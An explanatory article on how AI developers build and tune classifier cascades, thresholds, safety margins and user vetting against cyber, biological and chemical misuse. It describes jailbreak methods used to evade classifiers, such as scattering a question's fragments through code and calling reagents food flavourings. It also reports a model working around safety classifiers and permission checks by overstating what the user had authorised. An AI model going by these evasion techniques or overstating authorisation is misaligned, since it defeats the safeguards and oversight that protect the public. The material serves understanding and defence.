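# Classifier cascades for cyber, biological and chemical misuse, and the vetting of users and organisations

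## The parts of the system and the words used for them

Companies that develop large AI models put automated filters around their strongest models to keep people from using them for cyberattacks or for making biological and chemical weapons. These filters are called classifiers. A classifier is a system, usually a smaller AI model, that scores a user's request, the model's reply or both for a defined kind of harmful content. Developers can arrange several classifiers in a cascade, in which an early stage that uses little compute decides what a later stage that uses more will examine. They also check the identity and work of some users, and let those who pass do more with the models than the public can. A hazard domain is a field in which a model's help could cause severe harm, such as cyber, biology or chemistry.

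### Two requests

A user might describe a flaw in a piece of server software and ask for a working exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in, to prove that the flaw is real. Security firms routinely write exploits because clients pay them to attack a system before someone else does, but an intruder could send the same request. In a 2026 post on the cyber safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, classifies exploit development as "high-risk dual use". Dual use describes knowledge or work that serves both legitimate and harmful ends. The request does not prove who is doing the work or under what authorisation, and according to Anthropic these facts separate the two cases.

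Suppose a second user mentions a vaccine laboratory and asks how to make a pathogen grow better in culture. This is a normal request. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. But someone building a weapon has to grow it too, and Anthropic adds that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

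A developer that has only the text of a request must treat both senders alike, so it either refuses the exploit to both the penetration tester and the intruder or provides it to both. Asking users to explain themselves does little good, since anyone can type a claim and models judge such claims unevenly. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than another Claude model, Opus 5.

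Knowing who the user is cannot replace the classifier. Most users will never go through a check, someone else can gain control of a checked account, and a genuine professional can still ask for something that no profession requires. Anthropic lets security professionals apply for looser safeguards, but it prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data at every level of access (*Cyber Verification Program*, help page).

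### The path of a request

Suppose the same exploit request comes from a tester at a security firm that Anthropic has approved. Anthropic's published descriptions suggest it would take roughly the following path.

The system first checks the account. Anthropic attaches permissions to accounts and groups of users, so nothing a user types in the conversation changes them. A firm that uses the developer console assigns permissions to a workspace, and a firm on the enterprise plan assigns them to a role. An account's access tier is the level of permission granted after vetting, and it determines which classifiers apply and how strictly. If a tester sends a request from a workspace without the permission, the ordinary safeguards apply despite the approval.

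A classifier then screens the request. If it finds nothing prohibited for that tier, the main model begins its reply, producing it in tokens (words or fragments of words). Screening continues during the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), describes a classifier that scores the tokens in batches as the model produces them, each time in the context of the whole conversation. A reply that begins harmlessly can therefore trigger the classifier partway through.

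The system makes a decision by comparing a classifier's score with a limit. In a system with one classifier, a score above the limit means the user gets either a refusal or a fallback, which is an answer from a less capable model. In a cascade, a high score at an early stage only causes an escalation, in which the system passes the exchange to the next stage for a closer look. An exchange is the user's request and the model's reply, read in the context of the conversation. The depth of the cascade is the number of stages an exchange can pass through before a final decision.

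Some misuse becomes apparent only after the requests have been handled. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on its strongest class of models. It uses the stored traffic to look for attacks spread across many requests and for new jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get a model to give help its safeguards are meant to prevent. The traffic also helps the company find harmless requests that the classifiers blocked by mistake. Thirty days was still the default in November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, although some eligible customers had exemptions. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw an approved customer's access if it sees activity that violates its policies.

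### Where a classifier can sit

A classifier on the request can stop a harmful exchange before the main model has written anything, but it is vulnerable to attackers who split the request into pieces. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, the attacker cuts a question into pieces, none of which looks like a harmful question by itself, and scatters them through a block of computer code as the return values of separate functions. The attacker then instructs the model to put the pieces together and answer.

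A classifier on the reply examines what the user would receive. Attackers try to evade it by disguising the answer. In the same tests, they got models to refer to chemical reagents as food flavourings, so a classifier without access to the request had only what looked like an odd recipe to assess.

An exchange classifier reads the request and the reply together. This makes it much harder to disguise a reply with code words, because the instruction to use them is in the request. Cunningham and colleagues replaced their separate request and reply classifiers with an exchange classifier for this reason. It was harder to break but cost more to run.

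The fourth position is inside the main model. As the model produces text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent the text so far. A linear probe is a classifier that takes these activations as input instead of the text. It multiplies each number by a weight learned from examples, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum into a value between 0 and 1. The probe adds almost no computation because the main model has to compute the activations anyway.

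### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier score is a value between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely an exchange is to be harmful. The system acts when the score reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags an exchange that scores 0.7 and lets through one that scores 0.3. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful exchanges but also flags more innocent ones. To catch more harmful exchanges without flagging more innocent ones, the developer needs a better classifier.

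The remaining terms are easiest to explain with numbers. The numbers below are invented and apply to a classifier trained on cyber and biological misuse but not chemical misuse.

| 1,000 requests | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, cyber or biological | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Harmful, chemical | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Legitimate | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All | 61 | 939 | 1,000 |

- The base rate is the share of all requests that are harmful: 20 in 1,000, or 2%.
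- The scope is the set of harms that the classifier is trained to look for, in this case cyber and biological misuse.
- Recall is the share of harmful exchanges within the scope that the classifier catches: 12 of 15, or 80%.
- Coverage is the share of all harmful requests, across hazard domains, that the whole system catches: 12 of 20, or 60%. It depends on both scope and recall.
- The false positive rate is the share of legitimate exchanges that the classifier flags: 49 of 980, or 5%.

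A developer could thus truthfully report a recall of 80% while two in five harmful requests got through, so a classifier's scope needs to be read carefully. Anthropic's cyber classifiers for Fable 5, for instance, do not cover game cheating, the theft of cryptocurrency wallets or scams that don't involve malware. Separate classifiers block some of the activities outside that scope, and Anthropic does not consider others harmful.

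Because the base rate of misuse is low, four in five of the flags in the table fall on legitimate requests, even though the classifier wrongly flags only one legitimate request in twenty. The proportion is far higher when misuse is rarer. If 100 requests in a million were harmful, all of them within scope, the same classifier would catch 80 of them and flag about 50,000 legitimate requests. Perfect recall would catch the other 20, whereas halving the false positive rate would spare about 25,000 legitimate requests. This is a large part of why much of the engineering effort goes into reducing false positives.

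Nobody knows the true base rate of harmful requests to a deployed model, because the requests that its safeguards miss can't be counted. Anthropic reported at the launch of Fable 5 that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but that figure includes both correct and mistaken flags. In one experiment, Cunningham and colleagues instead set the thresholds so that their classifiers would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots, and then had testers try to break through. If nearly all of those conversations are harmless, the refusal rate is close to the false positive rate. Recall is harder to measure because it depends on how hard people try to disguise what they want, so a figure measured on plainly worded requests may be a poor guide to recall against determined attackers.

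"False positive" also has a second meaning. In its post on biology safeguards, Anthropic uses the term for a flag on content outside the classifier's scope. Fable 5's biology classifier deliberately covers dual-use research, including virology, so by that definition a flag on the vaccine scientist's request is a correct detection, even though she is doing nothing wrong. Under the definition above, it is a false positive because the exchange is legitimate. Anthropic's count of false positives can therefore fall a long way while work like hers stays blocked. After its August 2026 update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research.

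Anthropic intentionally blocks a band of probably harmless requests, called a safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through.

### Refusals that come from the model itself

When a user gets no help, the cause may be a classifier or the main model's own training. Developers train their models to decline certain requests, which the models do as they write their replies. A classifier is a separate system with its own training and threshold. This is true even of a linear probe, which uses the main model's activations but does not change the model.

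A developer can switch a classifier off, or change its threshold, for one group of customers without changing the model. According to the System Card, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. The public gets Fable 5.1, with stricter safeguards in fields such as cybersecurity and biology, and vetted users can get Mythos 5.1, with some of those safeguards relaxed. Trained refusals are part of the weights, so both versions have them. This is why Anthropic warns approved security professionals to expect some model refusals as well as some classifier blocks on work that their tier allows.

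Separation also helps because training does not make a model perfectly reliable. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. The model appeared to be trying to finish the user's task. According to Anthropic, these and some related cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored.

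### Checking a person and checking an organisation

Identity verification confirms that a person is who they say they are. For Anthropic's cyber programme, an individual needs a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. These checks tie the account to a real person, whom the company can exclude and perhaps report, but they do not show what the person does for a living.

Organisation vetting checks that an organisation exists, does the work it claims and controls who uses its access. Anthropic asks for a legal name, an address and a business registration number, plus evidence of security work for the more permissive tiers. OpenAI requires life scientists to have a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply for their organisation, and a biology research purpose that fits the institution's mission. In the vaccine laboratory example, a passport would confirm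 the scientist's name, while the laboratory's records and mission would make it plausible that she needs to grow a pathogen.

### How the arrangement came about

Internet platforms used automated classifiers to find spam, abuse and sexual images long before chatbots were common, and AI developers adopted the practice for general content moderation. In early 2025 Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic published the first paper on Constitutional Classifiers, named after the "constitution", a written set of rules on permitted and forbidden content from which developers generate training examples. That system paired a request classifier with a reply classifier. It added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of production traffic, which limited its practical use, according to Cunningham and colleagues. In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 (BNN Bloomberg, *New AI model left hidden notes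 for itself*, 2025) with protections it describes as narrowly focused on certain tasks in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons development. A year later the company was no longer sure that a narrow focus was enough. In April 2026 it gave its next class of model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. In June it released one underlying model in two versions: Fable 5 for the public, with classifiers that covered most of biology and chemistry as well as offensive cyber work, and Mythos 5 for a small group of approved users, with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic kept this split for the next pair, announced in September in *Made with Fable 5.1*, and for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). OpenAI has taken a similar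 approach in biology. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, the company describes a less restricted version of its services for selected institutions and concedes that its standard safeguards can get in the way of beneficial research.

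## How each hazard domain separates harmful from legitimate requests

### From a written policy to a classifier

A classifier learns from examples, so the developer first has to write down what it should block. Anthropic does this in the classifier's constitution, which describes the safeguarded content it should flag and the allowed content it should not. In cyber, for instance, the constitution might class writing exploits as safeguarded and repairing a reported flaw as allowed.

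The developer then uses the rules to produce labelled example requests and replies, and trains the classifier on them to predict the labels. Anthropic followed this whole process in the summer of 2026, when it revised the biology classifier for Claude Fable 5. Over several weeks, its staff rewrote the constitution and spelled out the harmless uses in detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it still generally triggered on harmful content and dual-use research but blocked fewer ordinary questions.

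OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes two stages of classification. The first picks out conversations about biology, and the second uses a model to decide which category of a taxonomy, if any, a reply falls into. OpenAI uses the same categories to train the main model and to find accounts that a person should review. Because the second stage produces a category rather than a yes or no, OpenAI can open one category to approved laboratories and keep another closed to everyone.

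OpenAI tested this second stage on deliberately hard material, including replies that an earlier version had missed and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk content. The classifier caught 84% of the harmful replies (its recall), and 65% of its flags were correct (its precision). The rates on everyday traffic would be different, but the test suggests that even a model that reasons about what it reads has difficulty with borderline cases. OpenAI accepted the low precision to catch as many dangerous exchanges as possible.

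### The safety margin

No classifier separates harmful from legitimate requests perfectly, so the developer also has to choose which kind of error to favour. Anthropic sets its classifiers to let a request through only if it looks very clearly safe, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). This creates a safety margin, which consists of requests that the written policy allows but the classifier blocks.

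The margin should be wider when letting a prohibited request through does more harm relative to blocking an allowed one. Let p be the probability that a request belongs to a category the policy rules out, M the harm from letting such a request through, and B the harm from blocking an allowed one. Blocking does less harm on average when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × B, which means when p is greater than B / (B + M). If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the developer should block above p = 50%, and there is no margin. If a miss is 99 times as harmful, the developer should block above p = 1%, and the margin consists of every request between 1% and 50%. These figures are invented, and Anthropic explains its own choice in words and diagrams, but the formula shows why a developer that fears a catastrophe would accept a great many mistaken blocks. A better classifier gives fewer requests middling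 probabilities, so the same caution blocks fewer innocent people.

Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model. At the launch, Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, acknowledged to Fortune (2026) that the safeguards would initially block some benign requests. A wide margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Anthropic points out that a jailbreak that gets a request only slightly past the boundary tends to reach material in the margin, where an attacker has little to gain.

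The margin can be wider for riskier accounts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trained the model with a second, stricter refusal boundary that it can switch on for accounts it considers higher risk. In cyber, this boundary excludes most of the dual-use scenarios that the standard policy allows. The model applies it through its own refusals, without a classifier.

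Narrowing the margin would not help the vaccine scientist, because the policy prohibits her request and a more accurate classifier would block it more reliably.

### Cyber

In July 2026 Anthropic published the four categories that it trains Fable 5's cyber classifiers to tell apart.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems; moving stolen data out of a network | Block all of it |
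| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; exploit development; finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block it until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other models or tools can already find; testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
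| Benign use | Secure coding; installing patches; taking malware apart to understand it | Allow it, apart from mistaken blocks |

Requests about a single software flaw can be benign, low-risk, high-risk or prohibited. Asking about a flaw that became public years ago is benign, as is repairing one that a colleague has reported. Searching a program for an unknown flaw is low-risk or high-risk, depending on how hard the flaw is to find. Writing code that uses the flaw to break in is high-risk, and building that code into malware is prohibited. Similar tasks can be classified very differently. For example, analysing a piece of malware is benign, but debugging it so that it runs properly is prohibited.

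Anthropic prohibits a task when it helps attackers far more than it helps defenders, which the company concedes is a matter of degree. Defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading security software, to test whether their own systems would detect them. Anthropic still prohibits these techniques because they can do great harm and appear frequently in real attacks.

Requests to find security flaws are the hardest to judge, because defenders can't repair flaws they haven't found. Anthropic accepts the long-standing view among security specialists that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers. It therefore judges these requests by what the model adds. If many widely available models could find the same flaw, Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find and fix it. If only Fable 5 could find it, or if it is a complex flaw that usually takes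 a top expert to find, Anthropic wants the classifier to block the request.

Under this test, the line moves whenever other models improve, even if Fable 5 stays the same. Anthropic uses the same reasoning to explain its scale for jailbreak severity, with the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a common piece of software that became public in December 2021. A model that could have found the flaw then would have given an attacker something no other tool offered. Every scanner now detects it, so a model that finds it today adds nothing.

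The test is a reasonable policy, but it is hard for a classifier to apply. A request to check code for security problems reads the same whether the code contains a trivial mistake or a flaw that no other model could find, so a classifier that reads only the request can't distinguish the two cases. One that also reads the reply has more information, but it would still need current data on what other models can do, and training examples from a few months earlier may be out of date. The test also makes one company's safeguards depend on its competitors' behaviour, since any developer that releases a strong model with weak safeguards raises the baseline for everyone else.

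Anthropic may have relaxed its restrictions on cybersecurity requests. According to Qiaeru's *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a personal blog post, Anthropic said at the September launch of Fable 5.1 that this version can spot vulnerabilities in code. Anthropic still tells Fable 5.1 users on its help page to expect frequent fallbacks in cybersecurity, so any relaxation was partial.

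OpenAI decides which cyber uses of GPT-6 Astra to restrict partly by their scale. For users outside its trusted access programme, it restricts large-scale vulnerability searches by AI agents and the development of chained exploits. Scale is a more practical criterion than difficulty in one respect, because a monitoring system can count an account's actions without having to assess how hard each flaw was to find.

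In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, a borderline case for Anthropic's policy. The finding led to the model's temporary withdrawal. In one instance, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

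Finding these vulnerabilities was low-risk when judged by what the model adds, so the classifier should have blocked it only as part of the safety margin. It is less clear how to classify the demonstration code. Exploit development is on the high-risk list, with no exception for exploits that weaker models can write, yet Anthropic described the whole episode as a borderline case involving routine defensive work. The comparison with other models thus seems to influence its judgement of exploits as well. Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, in effect widening the safety margin to cover behaviour it considered mostly harmless. It conceded that this version flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

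### Biology

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology blocked. Its capability assessments indicated that the model could give a malicious user significant help unavailable elsewhere, and it had not yet built a classifier that could reliably separate that help from ordinary biology. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology. It chose to release the model on time, even though this meant blocking legitimate requests from biologists.

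The August rewrite of the constitution was the first large step back from that position, and it cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own testing. It mainly helped people interpreting laboratory results, trying to understand symptoms or studying biology, and healthcare professionals with clinical questions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, as did drug design, which Anthropic names on its help page.

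The 85% figure counts only fallbacks, which Anthropic could have eliminated by switching the classifier off. To judge the update, an outsider would also need to know how many harmful requests the classifier missed before and after. In the main text of its announcement, Anthropic gives no such number and says only that it verified that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research content. A classifier that better distinguishes harmful from legitimate requests could avoid most of the mistaken blocks without letting more harmful requests through, whereas moving the threshold would let through some that used to fall just inside the boundary. Anthropic attributes the change to better discrimination, which is plausible because it retrained the classifier on more detailed rules. It is not public how much of the change came from better discrimination and how much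 from a different threshold.

OpenAI has published its models' refusal rates for both harmful and benign requests, which lets readers judge the trade-off between them. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-6 Astra with requests it had already sorted into those a model should refuse and those it should answer, and evasive replies counted as refusals. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 82.9% of the harmful requests, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which cut the share answered by about half. Astra also refused 4.7% of the benign requests, up from 1%.

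OpenAI also draws the line in a different place. The biological taxonomy in the GPT-5 system card has three main categories:

- Biological weaponization is help that has been part of real weapons work and is unlikely to have any legitimate use, such as evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders.
- High-risk dual use is any help that meaningfully advances the design, modification, growth or deployment of a self-replicating biological agent, even when the purpose is a vaccine or a medicine.
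- Low-risk dual use is general scientific explanation that would not directly enable anyone to carry out laboratory work.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to refuse all weaponization requests and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, the public should get high-level insights that are useful to an expert but lack the detail a novice would need. OpenAI therefore draws the line by how usable the answer is, whereas Anthropic draws it for Fable 5 largely by subject. A virologist who asks an OpenAI model for help with a failed experiment should get an outline of the likely causes. If she asks Fable 5, the request goes to Claude Opus 5, which may answer in full but is less knowledgeable.

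Most errors occur in the middle category, dual-use requests. OpenAI scores how safely its models respond to biology prompts without help from classifiers. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.998 on severe prompts and 0.970 on dual-use ones, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.943 and 0.911, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.958 and 0.926. All three models did worse on dual-use prompts, even though the two later models had further training.

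A hospital doctor might ask Fable 5 what a laboratory report means for a patient with an infection. In June the safety margin covered this question because almost everything in biology triggered the classifier. Since August it should get through as a clinical task. If the doctor then asks how to grow the same organism in quantity, that is dual-use research, which the policy rules out for the public, so narrowing the margin would not let the request through.

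### Chemistry

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes a separate chemistry classifier in its published accounts, and both group chemistry with biology. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists cybersecurity and biology among the blocked areas, but not chemistry. Yet it also states that requests in "biology, chemistry, and life sciences" fall back to Opus 5, while offensive cyber requests fall back to Opus 4.8. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* likewise describes the launch safeguards as rerouting questions about both biological and chemical research. Anthropic may use more than one model to do this, but from the outside chemistry appears to be handled as part of the biology safeguards.

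OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out which capabilities require which safeguards, treats biological and chemical misuse as a single domain. OpenAI first applied the domain's stronger safeguards to ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks through a web browser. The GPT-5 system card names the safeguards after both fields, but the first stage only separates conversations about biology from all others, so it is unclear how a question in pure chemistry would have been handled. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a first stage that looks for either biological and chemical content or cyber content.

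The capability thresholds also group biology and chemistry together. According to the notes in *CB Threat Models*, Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and deploy "chemical and/or biological weapons" with catastrophic potential. The higher CB-2 threshold concerns novel weapons and teams that would otherwise need rare expertise. Because of the "and/or", a model can cross CB-1 through its biological capabilities alone, and chemistry then comes under the same heading. OpenAI's two levels focus even more on biology. Its system card for Astra illustrates them with a novice pursuing a known pathogen and an expert pursuing a new one, and all three of its detailed scenarios involve a pathogen.

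The evidence on chemistry is correspondingly thin. The LessWrong post *Review of the CB risk determination* agrees with Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Mythos 5.1 does not reach CB-2, but notes that only three experts gave feedback on what the model could contribute to chemical weapons. A panel that small may be enough to spot an obvious danger, but it is a weak basis for deciding how a classifier should separate an industrial chemist's requests from a poisoner's.

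Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, assessed four fields separately. They asked people with little training to write attack plans in each field, some with a model's help and some with only ordinary internet access. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Chemistry participants had to have taken at least one college course in chemistry, and biology participants one in the life sciences. The study confirmed material help from the model only in the radiological field. This was a controlled test of one model before its release, so the result doesn't carry over to other models, but it shows that risk can differ between fields that developers often treat as one.

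Toxins, which are poisons produced by living things, are the main argument for handling chemistry and biology together. Gupta and colleagues define chemical weapons as toxic chemicals that harm the body through a physiological or biochemical reaction, and biological weapons as living organisms or toxins that come from them. Ricin, a poison from the castor plant, fits both definitions, and the study classifies it as biological. OpenAI's high-risk category for GPT-5 covered agents that replicate themselves, which toxins do not, but the system card lists only the most important parts of the taxonomy, so it is unclear how toxins were classified. The Astra card explicitly includes help with producing or modifying a toxin among the restricted kinds of biological and chemical assistance.

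Questions about how to produce or alter a toxin, how it harms the body, and how to design a drug from it belong to both biology and chemistry. Drug design can be entirely benign. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a medicine for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A joint classifier doesn't have to decide which field such a question belongs to. It also suits the way researchers work. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* presents protein design and analytical chemistry together as typical of early drug development.

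The drawback is that Anthropic set the safety margin with pathogens in mind, but it also applies to chemists' requests. Suppose a doctor in an emergency department asks Fable 5 how a plant toxin damages the body because a child has eaten some seeds. The August update was supposed to help with clinical tasks, but toxicology is still on the list of subjects that fall back. The published rules don't make clear whether the classifier would allow the question as clinical or flag it as toxicology. Flagging it would seem to be a clear example of the safety margin catching a harmless request, since treating a poisoned patient doesn't give anyone a weapon. OpenAI's taxonomy provides a clearer answer because it classes a general explanation of how a poison acts as low-risk, whoever asks for it.

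### Why the line is harder to draw in some domains

A cyber request often contains some evidence of its purpose. Ransomware has almost no legitimate use, and a user may mention whose system they want to enter. But a user can also spread individually acceptable steps over several sessions and accounts, so that each conversation shows only part of the work. OpenAI therefore assesses cyber risk over a whole operation. In biology, a single laboratory step, such as growing a pathogen, reveals much less about the user's purpose. OpenAI gives more weight to persistence here because it expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help with troubleshooting. It worries less about one reply that gets past its safeguards than about repeated attempts from the same account. Chemistry probably resembles biology in this respect, though neither company discusses it separately.

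The worst cases also differ. OpenAI's cyber scenarios include an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of industrial control systems and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. A pathogen can spread from person to person long after the attacker has stopped. A chemical agent does not reproduce, so the harm depends on how much of it someone can make and deliver. Under the formula for the safety margin, the more harm a missed request could do, the lower the probability of misuse at which blocking makes sense. This fits Anthropic's decision to block nearly all biology at launch while leaving benign cyber work open. Chemistry on its own might likewise justify a narrower margin than biology, but grouping the two gives them the same margin.

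Every domain gets many legitimate requests, but how closely they resemble harmful ones varies. Most people who ask about biology want to know about their health or their homework, and these questions have little in common with growing a pathogen. That helps explain how one rewrite could remove so many fallbacks. In cyber, the common legitimate request closely resembles the harmful one, because a programmer looking for a flaw to fix does much the same work as an intruder. Anthropic's billing rules are further evidence of this difference. The company charges for some requests that its biology classifier blocks before any output, but not for the equivalent cyber blocks. It explains that biology is among the categories with its lowest false positive rates, though it gives no figures. Its definition of a false positive also leaves out the researchers whom the policy blocks on purpose, which makes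 biology look better in the comparison.

Authorisation matters most in cyber, where a client's consent turns a break-in into a penetration test. In biology, an answer given for a good reason is just as dangerous if it reaches someone else, so an approved laboratory has to show both that its work is genuine and that it can keep the material and the knowledge secure. OpenAI therefore considers an applicant's biosafety and security controls, and still blocks weaponization requests from those it approves. The position is less clear for chemists, because Anthropic designed the relaxed safeguards of Mythos 5.1 for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and OpenAI's two programmes are for cyber and biology. A drug company's chemists would fit the life-science route, but no programme obviously covers someone who studies industrial solvents or pesticides.

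## How depth, delay and coverage trade against one another

The most accurate classifiers are large models. Running one on every exchange would be expensive and would delay every response, even though most exchanges are about harmless subjects such as recipes and homework. A cascade avoids most of the expense by running the large classifier only on exchanges that a small one can't clear.

The idea comes from computer vision. In *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, Viola and Jones (2001) described a program that finds faces in images quickly enough to work on live video. Such a program has to check every position and size at which a face could appear. This means checking about 50,000 windows per image, of which at most a few dozen contain a face, according to their *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*. The detector's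 first stage made only two simple brightness comparisons. With its threshold set low enough to pass every face in a validation set, it still rejected 60% of the windows without one. Each later stage was more thorough and ran only on what the earlier stages had passed. The complete detector had 38 stages, but on average fewer than two ran on each window.

Like face detection, misuse detection involves finding rare targets in a very large volume of harmless material. The main difference is that people who want to misuse a model often rephrase their requests until one gets through.

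### Two decision rules

Let K be the depth of a cascade. Under the two-threshold rule, each stage has a lower and an upper threshold for its score:

- If the score is at or below the lower threshold, the system clears the exchange, and no later stage examines it.
- If the score is at or above the upper threshold, the system flags the exchange immediately.
- If the score is between the two, the system escalates the exchange to the next stage.

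The last stage of a cascade cannot escalate a case, so it has a single threshold. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) use a probe and a language model to detect requests to Google's Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. The probe decides the cases where its score is very high or very low, and the language model decides the rest.

The strict rule removes the upper threshold from every stage except the last. Earlier stages can then only clear an exchange or escalate it, so the system blocks an exchange only if every stage finds it suspicious. Viola and Jones built their detector this way. Cunningham and colleagues also escalate whatever their first stage flags instead of refusing it, and note that this lets the first stage make more false positives. A mistaken escalation adds some computation and a short wait, but does not itself deny the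 user an answer as a mistaken refusal would.

Developers usually set the thresholds by trying many combinations on test data and comparing the errors and costs. Kramár and colleagues minimise a weighted average of error rates, in which the false positive rate on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as the share of attacks missed. Because the weights apply to rates rather than counts, one missed attack still counts as much as 10,000 false alarms on ordinary traffic if one exchange in 100,000 is harmful.

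### The formulas for the strict rule

For a given stage, let r be its recall on the harmful exchanges that reach it, and f its false positive rate on the legitimate exchanges that reach it. Stage 1 passes a share r₁ of the harmful exchanges, stage 2 passes a share r₂ of those, and so on. The recall R and the false positive rate F of the whole cascade are therefore products:

R = r₁ × r₂ × … × r_K

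F = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_K

Viola and Jones illustrate these formulas with a ten-stage cascade in the journal version of their work. If each stage passes 99% of faces and 30% of other windows, the cascade finds about 90% of faces and wrongly accepts about 6 in a million other windows. Ten mediocre filters can therefore make a very selective one, provided each keeps almost everything it should. Deeper cascades need higher recall at each stage. To catch 95% of harmful exchanges overall, each stage needs about 98.3% recall in a three-stage cascade and 99% in a five-stage cascade.

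The cost and delay formulas also need the share of exchanges that each stage escalates, e. Every exchange pays for stage 1, a share e₁ also pays for stage 2, and a share e₁ × e₂ also pays for stage 3. With c for the cost of a stage and d for its delay, the expected cost C and the mean delay D per exchange are:

C = c₁ + e₁c₂ + e₁e₂c₃ + …

D = d₁ + e₁d₂ + e₁e₂d₃ + …

When harmful exchanges are rare, nearly every exchange a stage escalates is legitimate, so e is almost equal to f. The number of attackers therefore barely affects the cascade's running cost, which depends on how often the early stages flag ordinary users by mistake.

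The two-stage system of Cunningham and colleagues is a check on the compute formula. Its first stage uses about a third as much compute per input as its second and escalates about 10% of traffic. With the second stage's compute per input set to 1, the formula gives 0.33 for the first stage and 0.10 for the second. The first should therefore account for 77% of the total, which is the figure they report.

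The delay formula assumes that the stages run one after another while the user waits. A developer could start both stages at once to save time, but would then pay for the second stage on every exchange. Under this formula, a cascade saves time only if its early stages are fast, and cheap stages are not always fast. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested a cascade whose middle stage runs on ordinary processors in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*. That stage costs less than half as much per request as the neural network behind it, but takes 49 ms, compared with 24 ms for the network on a graphics processor. On familiar kinds of attack, the whole cascade averaged 33 ms, which is slower than running the network on every request.

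### An invented example

Suppose a developer handles 10 million exchanges a day, and 100 of them are harmful, all of them within the classifiers' scope. The cascade follows the strict rule. The numbers are invented, and the unit of compute is one run of stage 2.

| | Recall on what reaches it | False positive rate on what reaches it | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 10 ms |
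| Stage 2 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 1 | 800 ms |
| Stage 3 (optional) | 0.95 | 0.10 | 10 | 3 s |

With two stages, stage 1 escalates 98 of the 100 harmful exchanges and about 500,000 legitimate ones. Stage 2 then flags about 93 of those harmful exchanges (95%) and about 5,000 of the legitimate ones (1%). The cost per exchange is 0.01 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.06, about one seventeenth of the cost of running stage 2 on everything. The mean delay is 10 + 0.05 × 800 = 50 ms.

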